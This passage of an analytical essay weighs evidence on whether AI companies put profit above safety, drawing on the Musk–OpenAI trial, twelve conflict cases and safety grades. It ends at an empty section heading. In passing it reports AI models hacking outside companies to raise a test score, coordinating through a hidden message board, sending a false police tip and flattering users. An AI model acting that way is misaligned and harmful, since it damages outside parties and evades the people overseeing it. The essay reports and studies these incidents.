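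OpenAI's founders thought they would eventually need $10 billion, but they didn't need it immediately. In November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the following year, and noted that more "wouldn't make us move faster". Even $150 million was about four times what Musk gave in total.

Brockman's ranking of his options is harder to explain by money alone. He put a b-corp with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do "our own thing" third. A nonprofit would have given him no shares, while a new company could have made him rich. If he had wanted only the billion dollars, he would surely have put the nonprofit last. OpenAI chose which notes to publish, but the ranking fits the notes that Musk's lawyers used, since both show that Brockman preferred a for-profit company.

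His notes are therefore much better evidence that money was one strong motive among several than that it was the only one.

### Who would control OpenAI

The founders also argued over who would control OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children when he died. OpenAI says Musk also demanded a majority of the shares and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

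Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each. For an 11% stake to be worth $1 billion, the company would have to be worth about $9 billion. Since they were willing to let Musk own more than half, the talks probably failed over control rather than how to divide the money, which matches OpenAI's account.

Altman told the court that the founders thought no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). That is a good reason for people who care about the mission to refuse Musk control. But refusing him also left them with the power, so we can't tell from the refusal whether they opposed control by any one person or only by Musk.

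Musk's own record is mixed, but several parts of it don't look like greed. In September 2017 he told the other OpenAI founders to start their own company or commit to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was funding their startup for free. In 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm, and in 2026 he sought no damages for himself.

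Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge had found evidence implying that Musk once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. He created a public benefit corporation for the purpose in September 2017. By the time of the trial, he was running a rival company and had bid $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). A win for Musk would have removed OpenAI's leaders and could have derailed its share listing.

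Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk that the enormous value of AGI could make safety "a secondary consideration". When asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI, Russell said yes.

### What each side left out

Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the full call notes, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a b-corp or an ordinary corporation. The shortened quotation makes him sound opposed to the change he was planning. The judge's order also quotes "philanthropic endeavor" without the rest of his sentence.

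The most damaging of Brockman's notes also read differently in context, though not always in his favour. In November 2017 he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's filing left out the next part, where Brockman drafted an alternative statement saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. The full passage reads more like an attempt to avoid lying than a plan to lie.

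Further down, though, Brockman wrote that if they went ahead without Musk, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI says Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's terms, which he never did, and that "No one ever lied to Elon". But Brockman had already sent word to Musk in September that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Someone who cared only about money would have little reason to write that in his own notes, although having the scruple doesn't mean he acted on it. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, about a year after Musk left the board. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms, and Musk hadn't replied.

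OpenAI's post also leaves out Brockman's question about $1 billion and his remark about making the billions, the two passages that most clearly suggest a profit motive.

Journalists shortened the notes further. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie". He actually said that a promise to stay a nonprofit would be a lie if they then broke it.

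Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had less reason to take sides. In March 2018, the year before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, he read about Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open project so that it could become a "closed, for profit thing". Scott was guessing about the donors, and he couldn't know the founders' motives. But his email shows that an informed outsider saw the plans as a break with the mission at the time, not only Musk years later.

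### A verdict about dates

On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jurors deliberated for two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune reports that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The jury answered only questions about the deadline, so it didn't decide whether anyone had betrayed a charity, or why. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

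People on both sides have claimed more than the court decided. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the January order confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances to enrich themselves. The judge wrote only that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, and at that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. OpenAI's win on the deadline doesn't clear its founders of the profit motive either.

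### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about his honesty and his handling of safety and commercial products. Altman returned five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

In Musk's case, his lawyer Molo told the jury that five witnesses had called Altman a liar under oath: Musk, Sutskever, Murati and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. CP24's *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that every other witness had contradicted Musk. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, but that there had surely been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth.

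If the five are right, readers have reason to discount what Altman says about his own motives. But readers still wouldn't know what those motives are, because people lie for power, for a cause or to avoid an argument as well as for money.

Murati testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model at the time, didn't need a review by the company's deployment safety board. Skipping a review gets a product to customers sooner, so this could have been a conflict case. But Altman might have thought that a variant of an existing model didn't need a review. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know the company's rules for reviews and what Altman knew about the model's risks when he spoke to her.

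Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a long investigation of Altman, apparently Ronan Farrow's for The New Yorker, which describes a secret deal with Brockman and Sutskever. Altman would get the title of chief executive, and in return he promised to resign under certain conditions. A deal about who gets the top job fits a wish for power better than a wish for profit. The investigation also reports that some board members thought continuing doubts about the official report on his dismissal might justify a new inquiry. Reporters can promise their sources anonymity, which helps people speak freely but leaves readers unable to judge what those people might gain.

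### What investors hear

Companies also describe their priorities to investors, who can sue if misled. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit arm, saying that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for rights to up to $20 billion of the profits. The nonprofit would receive the rest only after investors had reached a total cap of more than $250 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap.

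Investors such as Microsoft could have accepted the warning and still been seeking profit, and OpenAI could have been seeking profit when it gave the warning. An investment that pays 20 times its cost if it succeeds, and nothing otherwise, breaks even on average with a 5% chance of success. Venture capitalists routinely make bets like this, expecting most to fail.

The risk warnings in a share-listing document, such as Anthropic's about insurance, are weak evidence for a similar reason. A company that feared a catastrophe would include such a warning, but so would a profit-first company whose lawyers feared a lawsuit over leaving it out. A disclosure would be more informative if it named a product the company had delayed for safety and estimated the lost sales, because investors would dislike that news and the company could have given another reason for the delay.

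### From a few leaders to leaders in general

The trial made public the private files of a few people who had worked together at one company. One of them, Musk, now runs another, but the trial produced no similar record for the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. If each of the five frontier AI companies has ten leaders, then Altman, Brockman and Musk are three of 50. Even proof that all three put profit first would show only that at least 6% of those leaders did.

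This evidence may not be typical, either. The case reached a jury because a very rich co-founder had fallen out with the others, and people fighting over a company may think more about money and control than people who get along. Brockman is also unusual because he wrote down his doubts. A greedier founder who kept no notes would have looked better in court. Leaders who followed the trial have learned to be careful about what they write.

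Most of the documents are from 2017 and 2018, years before OpenAI had a popular product. At the time, Brockman was wondering how to make his first billion dollars. Someone with $30 billion might care less about earning more, or be more afraid of losing what they have.

The documents are also mainly about who would own and control OpenAI. The founders were choosing between a nonprofit, a B-corp and Tesla, and they could tell themselves that any of the three would serve the mission. They weren't deciding whether to give up revenue to make a finished model safer, so even a complete set of their papers from those years couldn't show what they would have done.

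## Decisions in which safety and revenue pulled apart

Since 2024, AI companies have often had to choose between selling a product and making it safer, a choice OpenAI's founders didn't face in 2017. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that Anthropic had tried to prioritise "prudence over profit". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claimed that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

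### Twelve conflict cases

The table includes decisions where safety staff or outside experts had good reason at the time to prefer one option, and that option looked likely to cost the company money or slow it down. The last column shows what the company did first, even if it changed its decision after an outcry.

| Company and date | Decision | Known cost or gain | Best profit explanation | Best safety explanation | Option taken |
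|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Let under-18s use companion chatbots despite staff warnings | Unknown | Teenagers' attention is valuable | Managers thought a ban on explicit chat was enough | Profit |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week | Kept its launch date | Waiting would have helped Google | A week was enough | Profit |
| Google, March 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety document | Earlier launch | Rivals were launching too | Google had already tested it | Profit |
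| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released a GPT-4o update that worried some testers | Began withdrawing it after three days | Users liked it in trials | Other tests found no problem | Profit |
| xAI, July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a safety document | Sold subscriptions at up to $300 a month | It was behind and in a hurry | It had tested the model privately | Profit |
| xAI, January 2026 | Limited Grok's abused image tool to paying users | Kept a reason to subscribe | Subscriptions | Paying users are easier to trace | Profit |
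| Anthropic, February 2026 | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Expected to lose over $150 million a year, perhaps billions | Loyalty of staff and customers | Preventing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Safety |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Signed a Pentagon deal | Won a contract, faced a boycott | Revenue and political favour | It thought its contract had enough safeguards | Profit |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Limited access to Mythos | Unknown lost sales | Publicity and fear of lawsuits | Time to repair vulnerable software | Safety |
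| OpenAI, July 2026 | Paused training after its models hacked other companies | Unknown | Another breach could have been ruinous | Preventing another breach | Safety |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Took two months to detect and report a false police tip | Unknown | Avoiding bad publicity | Nobody had noticed | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | Reputation and protection from theft | Better security and alignment | Safety |

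The table omits two well-known decisions. In one, Anthropic shut down access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, but only after the Trump administration put export controls on them, according to Masnick (2026). The company had no choice, so the shutdown isn't evidence of its priorities.

OpenAI chose not to list its shares in 2026. Sam Altman said listing would be unwise because work on safety and alignment was unfinished, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). But OpenAI was making heavy losses and could still raise money privately, so waiting may also have been more profitable.

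### Launches before the safety work was done

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test the company's new model, GPT-4o, for catastrophic risks. Leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before they had the test results. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to wait. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process," though GPT-4o didn't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, although the launch had been stressful.

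A year later, OpenAI tested an update to the same model. Automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said, including their delusions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

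This is weaker evidence of greed than it looks. The testers had a vague feeling and no measurement to back it up, and a company that delayed every update for that reason would release very little. Still, OpenAI put user approval ahead of its expert testers' unease. Its quick withdrawal of the update is little evidence against greed, because by then the flattery had become an embarrassment.

Google and xAI are in the table because each released a model before publishing a safety document for it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous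 capabilities, but the company published no safety document for about six weeks. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later backed some of Coxon's claims, called this reckless. He works for a competitor, but anyone could check that the document was missing.

If Google and xAI really did the tests, the delay didn't make the models more dangerous, but it stopped outsiders from checking the tests while millions of people were starting to use the models. Writing up finished tests costs very little compared with training a model, so a company that cared about safety even slightly would usually do it on time. The late documents therefore count against Google and xAI more than refusing to make an enormous sacrifice would.

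### Chatbots for teenagers and pictures for subscribers

The best evidence about Meta comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Reuters reported in January 2026 that internal documents in the case showed Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Safety staff had warned that the chatbots could have sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

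Two people had earlier told Reuters that Zuckerberg complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. A boring chatbot loses users, and Meta makes its money from users' attention. Investors can't have forced the decision, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and Meta was earning tens of billions of dollars a year. Of the seven profit decisions in the table, this is probably the hardest to explain by anything but a preference for growth, although the full set of documents might change that.

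The other case about sexual content involves xAI. Around the end of 2025, people used Grok to edit photos of real women and children to show them in revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government said this simply turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service, though xAI could have argued that payment details help the police find abusers. Several days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, xAI blocked such edits for everyone. Musk wants his chatbot to have fewer restrictions than its rivals, so his motive may have been partly ideological.

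### What refusing the Pentagon cost

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking when it refused on February 26, 2026 to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* describes threats to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to get its models without restrictions. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract the next day.

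Its executives put figures on the damage when they sued in March, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reproduces their statements:

- They expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.
- A partner had switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in revenue.
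- The dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million.
- Across the whole business, the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year that February, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Losing $150 million would have cut that by about 1%, and losing $2 billion would have cut it by about 14%, a large share for a company that was still unprofitable.

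A company asking a court for help has an incentive to make its losses sound large. Days earlier, Amodei had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Both statements could be true, because nervous customers might leave even if the label didn't legally apply to them, but each suited its audience. In April, a federal appeals court, a more neutral source, refused to suspend the label but said that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

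The refusal also brought in customers. Two days later, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). People who see the refusal as a publicity stunt often cite this ranking, but Claude was already near the top. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* quotes Anthropic as saying that the app was 42nd on February 8 and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. Around February 8, Anthropic was also running a Super Bowl commercial that mocked OpenAI's plans for advertisements.

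Downloads alone bring in little revenue. Most people use Claude's free version, and Huxiu puts business contracts at about 80% of the company's revenue. At $20 a month, it would take 625,000 new subscribers to replace $150 million a year, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion. At the time, ChatGPT had more than 20 million daily users and Claude had fewer than two million, according to figures in KQ2.

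The need to keep staff is a better profit-based explanation. Anthropic had promised its researchers that the mission came first, and giving in might have driven some of them away. Huxiu reports that 44 people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and only nine the other way. If rivals were paying tens of millions of dollars for one researcher, losing a few dozen could have cost Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon contract, but it's much less clear that it would have cost more than losing several billion dollars in sales.

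By September, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $60 billion a year. Its growth came largely from selling Claude to programmers and other businesses, and nobody can tell how much faster it would have grown without the Pentagon dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

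OpenAI, by contrast, signed a deal with the Pentagon after Altman had supported Anthropic's stand, and users started a "Cancel ChatGPT" campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. A few days later, Altman announced changes to the contract that he said would help prevent mass surveillance of Americans. If OpenAI's safeguards were as strong as the ones Anthropic had asked for, OpenAI gave up nothing on safety, and safety and revenue didn't conflict in this case. But Altman tightened the contract after the backlash, which suggests that he could have asked for more at the start.

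### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model to repair such flaws. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, about two months later, with extra safeguards that included passing suspicious requests to an older model.

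Anthropic hasn't said how much it could have earned by selling Mythos to everyone in April. Axios points out that it isn't clear the limits reduced Anthropic's revenue. Masnick thinks the announcement was somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the next one, and if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, the victims would have sued Anthropic. The company might also have lacked the computing capacity to serve every customer, in which case limiting access would have cost it little.

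The safety explanation is also strong. Someone who finds a flaw can attack within hours, while the fix can take months to reach every computer. A two-month head start would therefore help defenders, which fits what Anthropic did. A company that only wanted publicity could have announced that Mythos was frighteningly powerful and sold it anyway.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions have cost it a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public can't see. If that applies to Mythos, the decision was right but isn't much evidence about motives.

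### Pauses in training

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. Any company whose product had broken into other people's computers would want to know why before carrying on. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that could communicate through what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after the hack. The pause was sensible, but OpenAI might not have needed one if it had watched its models more closely.

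On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move from work such as pretraining to projects including alignment. They make up only about 2% of employees, but they are among the people who keep the company at the frontier.

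The forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The median estimate from the group's model is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He has a higher opinion of Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. If Anthropic continued this wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

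If the two-to-three-day figure is right and the delay hardly slows dangerous capabilities, it probably hardly slows Anthropic's products either, so the company has given up less than "six weeks" suggests. But Amodei said the delay was meant to make the model safer and harder to steal, which the forecast doesn't measure. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time to put serious controls in place.

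Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it to customers six weeks late would cost the company about $780 million in revenue. A three-day delay would cost about $56 million.

The delay might be profitable, since stolen weights would let a competitor sell a copy of Anthropic's most expensive product. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose such a trick. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reported that the announcement came 11 days after the listing. By then, investors had already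 handed over their money.

Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This could cost more than the training delay, because it withholds a finished product that customers would pay for.

### The false tip to the police

In July 2026, during a test with access to the live internet, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In October, the company disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites. It also cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

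With a share listing coming up, a profit-first company would have had a reason to stay silent, but also a reason to disclose, because shareholders can sue over a hidden problem. Anthropic published its account more than two weeks before it made its filing public. The two months include the time before anyone noticed the tip. If an employee found the tip in July and managers waited until September to call the police, they chose to protect the company. If nobody found it until September, the cause was poor monitoring, which may also have a financial cause, but a much less direct one. The decision stays "unclear" in the table until somebody establishes when the tip was found.

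Anthropic's later account of incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders is more troubling. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that he thought didn't fit the company's safety mission, and Mowshowitz reproduces the list. One was a letter to Congress that attributed the incidents to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back this claim, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. A company with shares to sell would find a wrong setting a much more comfortable explanation than a model with bad goals, but employees might have believed the explanation because it was comfortable.

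### Counting the cases

The companies chose profit in seven of the 12 cases (58%) and safety in four. The remaining case, the police tip, is unclear, and counting it as a choice for profit would raise the 58% to 67%. Anthropic chose safety in three of its four cases, while the other companies did so in only one of their eight.

These figures don't measure how often companies choose safety over revenue, because the list was meant to include both outcomes and nobody picked the cases at random. The cases also became public in different ways. The companies themselves disclosed all four of the safer choices, but most people learned about the GPT-4o tests and Meta's chatbots from reporters and court documents.

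Quiet compromises on safety rarely become public. A manager who persuades a tester to drop a slow experiment won't announce it, and the tester may not think reporting it is worth risking her career. Some sacrifices of revenue stay hidden too, as when a team drops a profitable feature before anyone outside has heard of it. Most decisions of both kinds are probably too dull to make the news.

If each of the five companies faced 20 conflicts between safety and revenue a year, there would be 300 from 2024 to 2026, and the table would cover 4% of them. Companies chose profit in seven of the known cases and safety in four, so the share of all 300 decided in favor of profit could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

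The count also depends on which decisions qualify. A strict judge might exclude the two late safety documents because the companies say they had done the tests, OpenAI's Pentagon contract because it may have contained enough safeguards, and OpenAI's pause because the company had little choice. That would leave four decisions that favored profit, three that favored safety and one unclear case, so it would no longer be certain that most favored profit.

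A critic of Anthropic could instead add cases. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's chip team, $500 billion of deals for computing capacity, heavy use of that capacity to speed up AI research, and Claude's growing role in that research. Amodei calls these ordinary business. If all four counted as choosing growth over safety, Anthropic would have taken the safer option in three of eight cases rather than three of four.

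Weighting the cases by importance would change the result again. The table gives one row each to Google's late document, which probably cost nobody anything, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon, which may have put billions of dollars at risk.

### One act that truly cost a company

Sceptics often ask for one example of an AI company making a substantial sacrifice for safety that didn't end up improving its products, its image or its ability to raise money. One good example would refute the claim that companies never make such sacrifices, so it doesn't matter here that the table isn't a random sample.

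The second half of the challenge is unfair, though, because managers who expected a decision to reduce revenue were making a sacrifice, even if the decision later paid off.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon comes closest to a clear case of safety and revenue conflicting. The threats were explicit, the likely losses were large, and the company could easily have accepted what its rivals accepted. It could have expected some goodwill from staff and customers, but it would have had to be very confident to expect that goodwill to be worth billions of dollars. However, all the public estimates of the damage date from after the refusal, and most come from Anthropic's own executives. A forecast that the board saw before February 26 would be far better evidence. Without one, how much the refusal should change a sceptic's mind depends on how likely they think a company interested only in money would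 have been to take the same gamble.

Amodei's reply to Calvin included several other possible examples. One is Anthropic's policy of not selling to companies based in China, which Amodei estimates has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. But the policy also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, and Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so safety is only one of three plausible motives.

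The filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons are a less famous example. Strict filters also block some legitimate scientists, who may take their business elsewhere, and few customers choose a chatbot because it refuses more questions. That makes the filters harder to dismiss as marketing than the fight with the Pentagon. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to use them, because a pandemic traced to Claude would destroy the company. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the sales it loses to the filters.

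Comparable sacrifices by the other four companies are harder to find. OpenAI's pause in July is the closest example, but it followed a disaster, and OpenAI hasn't said how long the pause lasted or what it cost. Google, Meta and xAI may have given up profitable products for safety without telling anyone, but no large, well-documented example seems to be public.

Anthropic's pause on general releases may eventually provide clearer evidence. The company is now listed and must publish quarterly results. If its sales suffer while competitors release new models, and it still waits for better filters, sceptics will have an example of a company giving up measurable revenue for safety.

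## Company-wide measures: safety grades, spending, promises and lobbying

Another way to compare AI companies is to ask the same questions about each, such as whether it has a safety policy, how much it spends on safety and which laws it supports. The answers cover far more of a company's behaviour than a dozen well-known decisions do. But they mostly describe what companies do and say, so any conclusion about motives is an inference.

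### The AI Safety Index

The fullest set of grades comes from the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report concerns.

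Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. They judged each company against absolute standards rather than its rivals, and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
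| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, all scored below 0.9. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

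"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+, and the reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy.

### Whether an advocacy group can grade fairly

A few of the measures the institute chose reflect its own campaigns. A company gets credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. It also gets credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI didn't do this time. A careful company might not endorse the statement or answer the questionnaire.

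But those are two of the 37 indicators, and the five frontier companies would rank in the same order without the existential safety grades, which reflect the institute's special interest in human extinction. Their averages would then be about 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.1 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

Some of the reviewers have also taken sides in public. Stuart Russell helped with the grading weeks after testifying for Musk against OpenAI, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which helped organise the Pacing the Frontier petition. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check them for bias, though the F given to Musk's company, xAI, makes favouritism towards him seem unlikely.

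A bigger weakness is that the index depends mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score worse than a careless one with well-written policies.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is a company's written policy for preventing catastrophes. It usually lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, what the company will do if it finds them, and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these policies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, and gave "we will" more credit than "we may consider".

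Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median score of the 12 companies was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. A score of 34% means that the policy contains about a third of what the researchers would expect from a mature high-risk industry. They didn't assess whether the promised measures would work.

SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers did this work, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two rankings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

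They also disagree in places. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind on its written policy but did much worse in the index, which also covers areas such as safety research and harm to users. Anthropic's score may be out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed its May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Why the companies differ and why even the best score low

Anthropic's score in the index is about four times xAI's. This counts against the claim that every AI company cares only about profit, because if all five did and faced the same market, they would probably behave much alike.

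However, the companies are in somewhat different markets. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may want to read a supplier's safety documents before they sign a contract. Meta sells advertising, and xAI has been trying to catch up with its rivals. Managers who put profit first could reasonably reach different conclusions at these three companies about how profitable safety work is.

OpenAI and Anthropic make a better comparison, since they compete for many of the same customers, researchers and investors. They are 0.38 points apart in the index, while Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart. On written frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only one percentage point. So the differences are largest between the companies whose businesses are least alike, as we would expect if profit explained much of the variation. Even so, the differences make it harder to believe that the market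 leaves managers no choice.

Even the top-graded companies got low grades, which counts against the view that safety comes first. The D+ for existential safety may count less than some other grades because it may partly reflect how hard the problem is. Nobody knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people. But a company that put safety first might choose not to build such AI, although Anthropic's staff would say that others would build it instead.

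Other low marks are much harder to excuse, because they concern measures that already exist elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best policy on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and the median was 20%, although AI companies can adopt governance practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the 12 frameworks contained nothing about internal audits of AI risk, and only Anthropic's described a senior risk officer in any detail.

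OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if a model exceeds the risk level at which its own rules forbid release. Writing one would take almost no effort, and a company that puts safety first should rarely skip such an easy step, even if it can fail to solve a very difficult problem.

### How much goes to safety

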